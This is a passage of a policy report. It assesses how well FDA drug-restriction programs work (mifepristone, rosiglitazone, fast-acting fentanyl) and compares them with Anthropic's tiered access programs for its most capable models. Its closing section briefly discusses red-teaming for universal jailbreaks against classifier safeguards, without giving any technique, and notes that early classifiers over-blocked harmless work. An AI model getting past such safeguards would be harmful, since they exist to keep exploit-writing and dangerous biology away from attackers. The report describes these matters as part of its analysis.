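| Share using drugs instead of surgery | 2.2% | 8.3% | 31.4% |
| Severe adverse events, such as transfusion or intensive care | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Any complication | 0.74% | 0.67% | 0.69% |
| Later procedure to empty the uterus | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Pregnancy continued to birth | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

Rates can drift for reasons unrelated to a change in the rules, so the researchers used an interrupted time series. They fitted a trend to the years before 2017, extended it, and compared it with the rates they observed in September 2019, a month they had chosen in advance. The complication rate was 0.06 percentage points above the trend (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). More patients needed a later procedure, which was expected because abortion drugs fail more often than surgery does.

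The study is large, and the researchers could track outcomes for nearly every patient without relying on anyone to report them. They also looked for other changes in policy or practice that might have distorted the result and found none. But the main comparison was between unrestricted mifepristone and the years before Canada had the drug. The researchers left the restricted period out of the model because it lasted only ten months, too short to show a trend. Their result shows that abortion in Ontario stayed about as safe when many patients switched from surgery to drugs obtained on an ordinary prescription, but it does not directly show what the restrictions would have prevented. The unadjusted complication rates were 0.67% in the restricted period and 0.69% in the unrestricted period, which suggests that the restrictions would have prevented few complications.

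Most abortions in the last period were still surgical, so any harm from the drugs would be diluted in the overall figures. If the true increase in complications were at the top of the confidence interval and occurred entirely among patients who took drugs, their complication rate would have risen by about 0.6 percentage points. Because there were few severe events, the interval for them ran from less than half the expected risk to more than three times the expected risk. The figures for drug-induced abortions alone are reassuring. Of 25,744 in the first trimester, 0.76% led to a complication, and fewer than six led to a severe one. The researchers could not study deaths because data on causes of death arrive late.

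They also cite a more direct comparison from Britain, which relaxed its rules during the pandemic. Among 52,142 patients, those who received care partly by telemedicine, with an ultrasound scan only if they needed one, had about the same rates of success and serious complications as those treated under the earlier rules.

### The dispute over the American rules

The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 and for about two decades required patients to receive it at a clinic, doctor's office or hospital. It stopped enforcing that rule in 2021 and formally replaced it in 2023 with a system of certified pharmacies, which can mail the drug. Patients can now get mifepristone from a certified prescriber, or from a certified pharmacy with a certified prescriber's prescription. Pharmacies that ship the drug must use tracked delivery, according to Drug Topics (2026). The drug is approved only through 70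 days of pregnancy, and patients must sign an agreement form.

These rules were still in force in early December 2026, but both opponents and supporters of abortion rights were challenging them in court. Louisiana sued to bring back the in-person rule. In April a federal judge refused to restore it immediately and paused the case while FDA reviewed the program. The Supreme Court then blocked restrictions that a lower court had ordered (Walker (2026), *FDA “Study” on Mifepristone Revealed Weeks After SCOTUS Blocks Lower Court Restrictions*). FDA opposes restoring the in-person rule during its review, and the agency and the manufacturers told an appeals court that doing so would "threaten chaos" (Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*). In August another judge paused a suit by Texas and Florida that seeks to overturn the drug's approval (Common Dreams' *Court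 Lets US Abortion Pill Access Continue* (2026)).

On July 23, a federal judge in Virginia ruled for an abortion provider that had argued the restrictions on mifepristone were too strict, Talking Points Memo reports in *Federal Judge Rules That FDA’s Mifepristone Restrictions Are Excessive, Unscientific and Unlawful*. FDA must now reconsider its 2023 rules, as a court in Hawaii also ordered in October 2025. Among other things, it must compare mifepristone with other drugs that carry similar risks.

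The medical argument for an in-person visit is that a doctor can confirm how far along the pregnancy is and check that it is not ectopic (outside the uterus), since an ectopic pregnancy can rupture and kill the patient. In Ontario, doctors found ectopic pregnancies after 0.22% of abortions once the restrictions were removed, up from 0.15% before mifepristone became available, but the rate was already rising and was no higher than expected from the earlier trend. Some supporters of the rule also have a purpose unrelated to the drug's side effects, so complication rates cannot settle the whole dispute. O'Bannon (2026), in *The Abortion Industry Doesn't Care if Women Die From Abortion Pills*, writes approvingly of efforts to restore restrictions that would stop people from mailing the pills into states that oppose abortion.

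Three American medical societies, ACOG, SMFM and SFP, asked FDA in their *Citizen Petition* (2025) to end the program entirely, including the certification of prescribers and pharmacies and the patient form. They consider these requirements a barrier to care and, given the drug's safety record, medically unnecessary. Scientists inside FDA seem to have largely agreed about the drug's safety. *The US Food and Drug Administration's Regulation of Mifepristone* (2026) is based on 5,239 pages of agency documents from 2011 to 2023. According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), these documents show that FDA's reviewers repeatedly affirmed that mifepristone's risks were well understood, even as the agency kept certification and the form.

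Syfrah (2026) describes a randomized trial of the form at five clinics. The 637 patients received the usual counseling and then answered 12 questions about medication abortion, such as when to seek medical care. Half answered before reading and signing the form, and half afterward. The two groups were equally knowledgeable, according to RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection*. The form therefore seems to add little to what patients learn from good counseling, at least on the same day. The trial could not show whether the form helps patients whose counseling is poor, or whether it prevents complications.

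FDA's own review should produce more data soon. The agency's *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026), filed in October, describes a study of about 100,000 women who took mifepristone and about 100,000 in a comparison group. One planned comparison is with surgical abortion up to 70 days of pregnancy. FDA expects results by mid-December and a written report by March 2027, and will then decide whether to change the program. The agency has no permanent head, so an acting commissioner may make that decision, as Halpern (2026) points out in *Overton FDA Nomination Withdrawn*. Some health experts fear that the review will ignore established science, as Mogensen (2026) reports in *FDA just launched a study on the abortion pill*.

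The study is large enough that, if a complication affects 3 in 1,000 women after surgery, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 3.7 in 1,000 after mifepristone. However, women who choose drugs may differ from women who choose surgery, and insurance records, which supply much of the data, can miss women who pay for an abortion themselves. The study could show whether mifepristone is more or less dangerous than surgery, but not whether an in-person visit or a certified pharmacy makes it safer, which is the question before the courts. To answer that, FDA would need to compare women who received mifepristone under different rules.

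### Rosiglitazone: restrictions on evidence that weakened

Restrictions can also fail to prevent harm because the drug never caused it. Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In 2007 a Cleveland Clinic analysis that combined many earlier trials found that people taking the drug had a 43% higher risk of heart attack and a 64% higher risk of death from cardiovascular causes, according to BioCentury's *Avandia rosiglitazone regulatory update*. In 2010 FDA imposed a REMS that limited distribution and required doctors and patients to enroll. The number of users fell to a few thousand.

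Another trial, RECORD, had found no increase in heart attacks or deaths compared with standard diabetes drugs, but critics questioned how it had been run. Researchers at Duke University reexamined the trial's data to judge again which patients had suffered a heart attack or died of heart disease. They found problems in the trial's design but confirmed its results. In November 2013 FDA said its concern was "considerably reduced" and lifted the enrollment rules (American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013)). It acknowledged that some uncertainty remained. It later ended the program altogether, having found no new safety problems (Kelley, in *REMS no longer necessary rosiglitazone containing diabetes drugs*).

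FDA's decision in 2010 may still have been reasonable. Diabetes already raises the risk of heart disease, other treatments were available, and a 43% increase in heart attacks would have harmed many people. But if the decision was a mistake, the program could do little to correct it. Its few thousand patients had no comparison group, and they were unusual because they had chosen to stay on a drug with an alarming reputation. The better evidence came from a randomized trial separate from the program. By the time FDA lifted the restrictions, experts expected the change to make little difference in practice, according to AJMC's *FDA lifts Avandia restrictions but most find action moot*.

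### Why most programs remain unproven

To know how much harm a restriction prevents, researchers need to estimate how much would have occurred without it. More than 4,600 pregnancies were reported among isotretinoin users between 2006 and 2017, but that count alone doesn't show how many iPLEDGE prevented. The program achieved little for the burden it imposed if there would otherwise have been 5,000, but it was a great success if there would have been 20,000.

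Isotretinoin was sold for a period under weaker rules, but many other drugs have been restricted since FDA approved them, so there are no earlier American patients to use for comparison. Researchers can compare American patients with patients abroad, but countries differ in much more than their drug rules. Researchers can also wait until FDA lifts a program, as it did for clozapine in 2025, and see whether injuries increase. This requires hospital or insurance records that cover both periods. FDA has rarely required evaluations of this kind.

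It could create comparison groups by introducing or lifting a rule in stages. Everyone in the mifepristone trial eventually signed the form, so the researchers got a randomized comparison without exempting anyone from the program. FDA could similarly have allowed home pregnancy tests for isotretinoin in randomly chosen medical practices first. Tens of thousands of patients who can become pregnant enroll in iPLEDGE each year, so a few years of data would probably show whether home testing raised the pregnancy rate by a third.

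## Audits, surveys and court records on how programs were run

Few restricted programs have had a comparison group, so FDA has judged most of them by manufacturers' reports. Government auditors and outside researchers have examined many of these reports. The most revealing reports concern a program for fast-acting fentanyl. Doctors in that program did well on surveys about safe use, but many patients received the drug even though it was dangerous for them.

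### How FDA graded its programs

FDA belongs to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose Inspector General audits its agencies. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013) covers 49 programs whose manufacturers had to report by the end of 2011. The auditors tallied what FDA's own reviewers had concluded about each one:

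| FDA's conclusion | Programs with elements to assure safe use | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
| The program met all its goals | 1 | 6 |
| The program did not meet all its goals | 8 | 13 |
| FDA could not tell | 8 | 9 |
| FDA's review gave no conclusion | 2 | 2 |

Only 1 of the 19 strict programs had clearly met its goals, but the other 18 did not necessarily fail to protect patients. When FDA found that a program had fallen short, it was usually because patients or doctors did not know enough about the drug's risks, and a program could fall short in this way even if nobody was hurt.

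It is more worrying that FDA could not judge 17 programs. In 8 of these cases the manufacturer had left out information, and in 5 FDA doubted the quality of the surveys. Across all 49 programs, 23 reports lacked something FDA had asked for. One manufacturer did not say how many pharmacies had lost their authorization for breaking the rules. FDA could fine a company for violating the program itself, but could not punish it for leaving out details requested only in the assessment plan.

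Problems also tended to persist. Of the 22 weaknesses from earlier FDA reports that the auditors examined, FDA noted 19 again in the next round. FDA was supposed to evaluate the strict elements of at least one program itself every year, but by the end of 2011 it had done so once, for isotretinoin.

FDA had requested surveys of patients or health professionals for all 49 programs, and received them for 40. In a 2012 paper, the agency acknowledged that some manufacturers' surveys were too small or unrepresentative, and that it had no objective standard for how much people ought to know. The auditors advised FDA to rely less on surveys.

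### What manufacturers have to measure

Most of the programs that consisted only of leaflets and letters have since ended. By May 2023, 59 of the 63 remaining programs had elements to assure safe use, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*.

Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato (2020), in *Adaptation for Regulatory Application*, examined what manufacturers of such drugs have to report. All three researchers worked at FDA or held appointments there. They took the assessment plans for 18 strict programs approved from 2014 to 2018 and sorted the 540 measures in them by type:

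| Type of measure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation and operations | 315 | The date the program's website opened |
| Outreach and enrollment | 112 | The number of newly enrolled pharmacies |
| Knowledge and safe use | 72 | Whether patients know the risks |
| Health outcomes | 30 | Side effects among patients |
| Lasting participation | 8 | How many hospitals enroll again |
| Unclear | 3 | |

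Health outcomes made up fewer than 6% of the measures, so a manufacturer could complete most of a typical plan without learning whether any patient had been harmed. This percentage doesn't account for the quality of the measures, and one reliable pregnancy rate may be more useful than twenty figures about a website. Some operational measures are also useful, such as the number of prescriptions from uncertified doctors.

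Operational figures are easy to collect because the program's computers and call center produce them automatically. Health outcomes are harder to measure because someone has to find out what happened to patients afterward, and the harms are often rare.

FDA has tried to improve the plans. In draft guidance from 2019, it asked for measures in five areas, including safe-use behavior and health outcomes. In a further draft in 2024, it asked manufacturers to explain how each part of a program is supposed to lead to the intended result.

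### Long-acting opioids: from outcomes to training

A program is hard to judge by health outcomes, even when its plan calls for doing so. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) describes a program for long-acting opioid painkillers. The program began in 2012 and aimed to reduce addiction, overdoses and deaths, mainly by offering doctors voluntary training. The manufacturers were supposed to train 192,000 prescribers within four years of the first courses, but they trained 88,316, or 46%.

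The manufacturers reported that both prescriptions and harms had fallen. FDA found that both had been falling since before the program started, so it could not attribute the decline to the program. It asked for better data but took more than a year to reply to one report. The manufacturers received its comments five weeks before the next report was due and submitted much the same analysis again.

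In 2018 FDA changed the program's goal from reducing harm to educating doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Most of its outside advisers had wanted to make the training compulsory. FDA declined because a mandate would have required a restrictive program for a very large class of drugs and might have kept patients from getting pain relief. The new goal is much easier to measure, but the program could meet it without preventing any overdoses.

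### The rules for fast-acting fentanyl

Fentanyl is an opioid 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. Several companies sold it in lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that act quickly through the lining of the mouth or nose. FDA approved these products only for cancer patients who have sudden surges of pain despite taking other opioids around the clock. Such patients are tolerant to opioids. In someone without that tolerance, even one dose can slow breathing enough to kill. The label defines tolerance as at least a week on 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid.

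A single program for all these products started in March 2012. Doctors and pharmacists had to complete training and enroll, patients had to sign an agreement with their doctor, and distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies. By the five-year report, the program had enrolled 8,151 prescribers, 42,665 pharmacies and 42,164 patients.

The program controlled who could prescribe the drugs much more tightly than who could receive them. Doctors did not have to document a patient's opioid tolerance with each prescription. At first they signed a form that included the words "My patient is opioid tolerant." After the manufacturers and some doctors complained that the rules restricted clinical judgment, the FDA changed the sentence so that doctors confirmed only that they understood the definition of tolerance.

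### What the surveys missed

Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the program through a freedom of information request. The documents include the manufacturers' reports and FDA's replies from 2012 to 2017.

In the surveys from the first annual report, 87% of prescribers, 86% of pharmacists and 91% of patients knew that the drugs were unsafe for people without opioid tolerance. After five years the figures were 92%, 88% and 89%. All of these were above the 65% that FDA and the manufacturers had agreed would count as adequate understanding. The program could have met that standard even if about 2,850 of its 8,151 prescribers had not known who could safely take the drugs.

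The people who answered may also have known more than those who did not. The manufacturers paid prescribers $125 each and stopped each survey at about 300 responses. Over five years, only 6% of the prescribers they contacted completed a survey, and the manufacturers did not compare respondents with nonrespondents.

Insurance claims data showed very different results. In the four-year report, the manufacturers checked whether patients had filled prescriptions for enough of another opioid in the week before they received fentanyl. Of 25,322 patients, 12,916 (51%) had not. The HHS Office of Inspector General gives a figure of 42% from the same report. A year later, the manufacturers analyzed each product separately, and the share ranged from 35% to 55%.

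Claims data can make patients look less opioid-tolerant than they are, because the data omit opioids that patients paid for in cash or received in a hospital. FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. But these gaps would have to be very large for the true share of non-tolerant patients to be close to zero. Many doctors probably knew the rule, as the surveys suggested, and prescribed the drug to non-tolerant patients anyway.

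The surveys contained evidence that knowledge and practice differed. In the two-year report, 39% of prescribers said they prescribed the drugs for chronic pain that was not from cancer. Two years later, 34% said so. The next survey replaced this question with one about what the label covered, and only 18% wrongly answered that it covered such pain. A reader who missed the change could mistake the drop from 34% to 18% for a large improvement.

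Doctors can legally prescribe fentanyl for kinds of pain not on its label, and they often have good reasons to prescribe off-label. In the four-year survey, about a third of the prescribers who did this gave fentanyl's effectiveness as a reason, and some said that other drugs had failed. Giving fentanyl to a patient without opioid tolerance is much harder to defend, because it can kill the patient whatever the cause of the pain.

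### Five years of requests for better data

FDA did notice the problem. Its replies, as Rollman and colleagues reconstruct them, mostly asked for more information:

| Manufacturers' report | What it showed | FDA's reply |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 14% of prescribers thought patients without tolerance could take the drugs | August 2014: keep track of doctors who prescribe to such patients |
| December 2014 | 15% of prescribers thought so | August 2015: analyze insurance claims |
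| December 2015 | 51% of patients in the claims data were not tolerant | November 2016: analyze the claims in more detail, by product |
| December 2016, with a supplement | 35% to 55% were not tolerant, depending on the product | December 2017: check the method; the program is missing its overall goal |

FDA took seven to eleven months to reply to each report, which left the manufacturers little time to act before the next one. It consulted outside advisers in August 2018 and announced stricter rules in March 2019. It approved the rules in December 2020, and they took effect in March 2021, more than five years after the first claims analysis and nine years after the program began.

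The HHS Office of Inspector General attributes much of the delay to FDA's reliance on scientifically robust data, which the manufacturers' reports did not provide. FDA had some reason for caution, since stricter rules could have left cancer patients in pain. But the share was too high whether it was 35% or 55%, so FDA could have required doctors to document tolerance while it waited for better figures. Those records would also have improved the figures.

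The manufacturers could also warn, suspend or remove prescribers from the program, and their rules listed prescribing to a patient without tolerance as a violation. Yet in their second through fifth annual reports, they reported no such prescriptions and did not report removing any prescribers.

The manufacturers found no violations because they relied on the program's own records, calls to its help line, and reports from companies and contractors. A doctor had little reason to report himself, and a pharmacist might not know what other opioids a patient was taking. The claims analysis, which did find thousands of such patients, was not part of this procedure. Insurance data sold for research often leave out names, so the manufacturers may have been unable to trace the prescribers. Even then, they could have used the results as a reason to audit doctors' records directly.

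FDA did not punish the manufacturers either. As of September 2019, it had not found them in violation of the rules of the two opioid programs. It told the auditors that a program can miss its goals through no fault of the company running it. FDA can fine manufacturers or declare a drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. The auditors considered these measures impractical for minor violations because they could cut off patients who needed the drug.

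### What changed when the program began

The manufacturers' claims analyses do not show whether prescribing had been even worse before 2012. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examined this using Medicare records of 99,601 prescriptions for fast-acting fentanyl from 2010 to 2014. One author worked at FDA. Like the Ontario mifepristone study, the paper projected the trend from before the rules changed and compared it with what happened afterward.

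Prescriptions for fast-acting fentanyl per Medicare member dropped by 27% when the program started. Opioid prescriptions in general did not change at that point, so a wider shift in attitudes probably does not explain the drop. But fast-acting fentanyl prescriptions began to rise again about a year later and returned to nearly their old level.

The program brought a more lasting improvement in who received the drugs. Before it began, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth when the program began and continued to fall by about 2% a month. The program may have prevented some of the most dangerous prescriptions, though many remained.

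This study and the manufacturers' analysis used different patients and different definitions of tolerance. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their average opioid dose was high enough over any of five periods, ranging from the previous week to the previous three months. The manufacturers looked only at the time immediately before the fentanyl prescription. A looser definition classifies fewer patients as non-tolerant, which probably explains part of the difference between 30% and 51%.

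The program was much less successful at directing the drugs to people with cancer. In the Medicare data, 72% of prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year. When the program began, prescriptions fell by 27% both for these patients and for patients with cancer. The extra paperwork apparently discouraged approved and unapproved uses equally. Using a broader definition of cancer patients gave a somewhat better result, but only temporarily.

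The number of doctors prescribing the drugs also fell and stayed down. When total prescriptions recovered, fewer doctors were writing more of them each.

### Insys and the sales of Subsys

Much of the recovery came from Subsys, a fentanyl spray that Insys Therapeutics launched in 2012. It became the most commonly prescribed of these drugs in the Medicare data. Figures presented to FDA's advisers in 2018 showed its prescriptions rising sharply while those for other fentanyl products fell, according to Pink Sheet's *Subsys Makes A Bad Impression On FDA REMS Panel Members*.

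In May 2019 a federal jury in Boston convicted Insys's founder, John Kapoor, and four other former executives of racketeering conspiracy. The company had bribed doctors to prescribe Subsys, mostly by paying them for educational talks that were often a sham. Prosecutors also showed that employees had called insurers while pretending to work for doctors' offices and lied about patients' diagnoses to get the prescriptions paid for. Insys paid its sales staff according to the value of the prescriptions they brought in, so they earned more when patients took higher doses. Kapoor was sentenced to five and a half years. Insys agreed to pay $225 million to settle federal investigations and filed for bankruptcy days later.

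The program had no defense against bribery. It checked that doctors had completed the training, which doctors taking bribes could also do. Fleischman and colleagues cite reports that Insys helped doctors and patients get through the program's requirements. Insys was also one of the manufacturers that ran the program, so it shared responsibility for finding doctors who broke the rules. The trial did not establish how much of the growth in sales came from bribery, and some patients who received Subsys had cancer and needed it.

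Because the manufacturers reported on all their products together, problems with any one product were hard to see. FDA did not ask for separate figures until it replied to the four-year report. FDA has an office that monitors drug advertising and promotion, but in 2020 the HHS Office of Inspector General had to recommend that the staff reviewing safety programs seek information from that office. Journalists were questioning the use of Subsys by May 2014, more than a year before the manufacturers produced their first claims analysis.

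### The stricter program and the end of production

The rules that took effect in 2021 addressed the main weakness. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers*, doctors had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription. Before dispensing, the pharmacy had to confirm the tolerance and check whether it had changed, for example by looking at state prescription records. Every outpatient joined a registry that tracked overdoses, addiction and accidental exposure, and doctors had to repeat their training and enrollment.

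The new goals no longer said that only "appropriate patients" should receive the drugs. FDA explained that it had meant the program to ensure that patients were opioid-tolerant, not necessarily to prevent doctors from treating other kinds of pain. The auditors feared that doctors would take the change as permission to prescribe more widely. Raeford Brown, an anesthesiologist who advised FDA, thought no program would solve the problem. In Pink Sheet's *TIRF REMS Debate*, he argues that FDA should never have approved these products.

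There was little time to see whether the stricter version worked, because on August 28, 2024, the manufacturers announced that they would stop making all fast-acting fentanyl products at the end of September. FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* states that the agency had not requested this and that fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drugs. The program accepts no new patients, doctors or pharmacies, but it remains in force as long as the drugs are approved. Some patients had found nothing else that worked as well. Anson's *Cancer Patients Abandoned When Fentanyl Painkillers Discontinued* describes people searching for alternatives before supplies ran out.

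The HHS Office of Inspector General had closed all four of its 2020 recommendations by March 31, 2025. It accepted an alternative to compulsory training for opioid prescribers. It also recorded that FDA had sought stronger powers over manufacturers, as recommended, but this does not mean that Congress granted them.

### Safety programs as a barrier to competitors

A company that controls a restricted channel can also use it to keep out rivals, and disputes over who gets access arise with AI models too. To win approval for a generic drug, a company must show that its version delivers the same amount of the active ingredient at the same rate as the original. It needs samples of the original to compare, typically a few thousand tablets or capsules. For most drugs, it buys them from a wholesaler. If the original has a restricted program, wholesalers may be unable to sell to anyone outside it,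 and the generic company then has to ask the original's manufacturer, its future competitor, for samples.

Some manufacturers refused, and the best-known dispute concerned Celgene, which then owned thalidomide and lenalidomide. The generic company Mylan sued Celgene in 2014, alleging that it had for years used its safety programs as a pretext to withhold samples. Celgene replied that these drugs cause severe birth defects and that it could not be sure another company would handle them safely. It said an injured baby would be a tragedy and could also expose it to lawsuits and damage confidence in the drug. It also argued that antitrust law does not generally require a company to help its competitors.

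The danger was real, but it could be managed without refusing every sale. The studies are small, and a generic company can exclude anyone who might become pregnant. FDA was willing to review the generic company's study plans and tell the manufacturer in writing that the protections were comparable to those of its own program and that supplying the samples would not break the rules. A manufacturer that still refused after such a letter had a much weaker safety argument. Celgene settled with Mylan for $62 million in 2019, so no jury decided whether Celgene's refusal had been illegal.

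The 2007 law that created the REMS system had already prohibited manufacturers from using the strict elements to block or delay generic drugs, but it gave generic companies no quick way to enforce the ban. In December 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets generic companies sue a manufacturer that will not sell them samples on reasonable commercial terms. If the drug has a strict program, the generic company must first get FDA's authorization, which depends on the company's safety precautions. The manufacturer then generally has 31 days to deliver the samples. A court can order the sale and impose a penalty of up to the manufacturer's revenue from the drug during the delay. The law also protects the manufacturer from liability if the generic company fails to follow the precautions, which addresses one of Celgene's main objections.

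Even after obtaining samples, generic companies normally had to join the original manufacturer in a single shared program and negotiate its terms and costs. AJMC's *Study Criticizes FDA Safety Oversight of Rapid-Release Fentanyl* mentions a 2016 suit in which 37 states accused the maker of Suboxone, an addiction treatment, of not taking part in the legally required shared program. The CREATES Act made it easier for generic companies to set up their own comparable programs.

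Jazz Pharmaceuticals went further and patented its program. Its narcolepsy drug Xyrem is a form of GHB, which criminals have used to sedate victims. Jazz supplied it through one central pharmacy with a database of every prescription, so staff could spot patients getting the drug from several doctors. FDA would expect a generic version to have similar protections, but a company that copied them risked infringing Jazz's patents. Jazz could argue that it had invested in a system that prevented abuse and was entitled to protect it like any other invention. Its competitors argued that a company should not own the only acceptable way to meet a safety requirement.

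The courts did not have to settle that question. The US patent office found several of the patents invalid because documents for an FDA advisory meeting had publicly described the system before Jazz applied for them. An appeals court agreed in 2018. In 2017 FDA had approved a generic version with a separate program, whose pharmacies had to check with Jazz's program for overlapping prescriptions. In 2023 the appeals court upheld an order for Jazz to remove another distribution patent from FDA's official list, where it had been delaying approval of a rival drug.

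Restricted distribution can block competitors even when no regulator requires it. In 2015 Martin Shkreli's company raised the price of Daraprim, a drug for a parasitic infection, from $13.50 to $750 a tablet. It sold the drug only through a closed network and barred buyers from reselling it to generic companies. Daraprim had no REMS, so the company could not claim that FDA required the restrictions. In 2022 a federal judge found that Shkreli had broken antitrust law, ordered him to pay $64.6 million and banned him from the drug industry for life.

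## What AI developers' access programs require

Celgene and Jazz restricted their drugs under rules FDA had approved. AI developers write their own rules in application forms, help pages and contracts. No federal law specifies what a restricted release must contain. Anthropic rewrote its rules several times in 2026 as it widened access to its most capable models. The US government helped shape some of the programs, and in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks.

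### One model in two versions

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, within a few weeks. Finding one can help a company repair its software or help a criminal break into it. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

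On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. It chose organizations where an attack on their software could cause a catastrophe. For most of them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, but the announcement did not list them.

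A week later Anthropic released a new model in two versions that differ only in their safeguards, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

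Anthropic can block the dangerous uses of a model and leave most of the others alone, whereas a drug company cannot sell the public a version of lenalidomide that treats cancer but cannot cause birth defects. Fable 5, a public model, made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests when classifiers blocked requests outright, but people who use the public version for other work lose much less. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap was larger on a coding test, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

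This arrangement works only if users can't get around the classifiers. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a publicly known vulnerability in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them on a large scale.

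The first classifiers also blocked a lot of harmless work, and Anthropic has since narrowed them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a version that lets the public search for software flaws but not write exploits for them. Programmers could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from its cybersecurity safeguards than from Fable 5's. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9.

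### Three tiers of access for security work

Until October, security teams had no standard way to apply for Mythos. Anthropic had been running a Cyber Verification Program for its Opus and Sonnet models, which gave vetted users weaker safeguards at a single level of access. On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

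| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | None by default for organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
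| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organizations | 25 | None |

Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe the security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. An organization must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let programs connect to the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require a stronger form of authentication and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

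For Red Team Access, an organization must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use, and it must show that it does this kind of testing. An established testing firm can do so with a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalog for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must be at least a year old, have at least two certified testers, publish information about its services and supply a recent test report, work contract or client reference. For Specialized Access, applicants must also explain what they cannot do in the tier below, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

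In six months, Anthropic went from limiting Mythos to about 50 organizations it had selected to letting independent researchers with a paid subscription apply for access, and they may get an answer in two days. These researchers would still get a more restricted version than a professional testing firm, since writing exploits requires Red Team Access. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, physical damage, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

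Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules automatically. If an organization that connects through the developer console exceeds its limit on users, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. A workspace also stays inactive until its security settings meet the requirements. Similarly, a pharmacist cannot dispense lenalidomide without an authorization number. However, the limit on users restricts the number of people rather than queries, and one person can direct many automated agents.

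Other rules depend on the applicant's honesty. An in-house testing team must state that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Doctors in the fast-acting fentanyl program also signed statements, but many prescribed the drug to patients without opioid tolerance. Anthropic can check a tester's requests for signs of misuse, but a request to attack a client's network with permission may look the same as a request to attack a stranger's.

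### Access through other companies' products

Approval normally covers only work on an organization's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the program for its clients needs separate approval for each service or product. The client may receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but may not give the model instructions or see its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that use the model in the background, but not yet for products that let customers send it their own prompts.

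Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when a user has direct access to the model and can try to steer it toward harm. Someone who can receive only a suggested repair or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. Since August 21, business customers have been able to use Mythos this way through Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning code. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, and a person must approve each repair before it is applied.

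This resembles dispensing a drug only in a hospital, where staff handle the product and the patient gets the treatment. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker who scans somebody else's code could exploit the resulting list of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic says Claude Security is for code the customer owns, so the protection depends partly on how well Anthropic can check ownership.

### Access for biology

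Anthropic runs a separate program for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The company is concerned that skills useful in medicine could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested how well several AI models could predict the effect of genetic changes on the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialized protein models.

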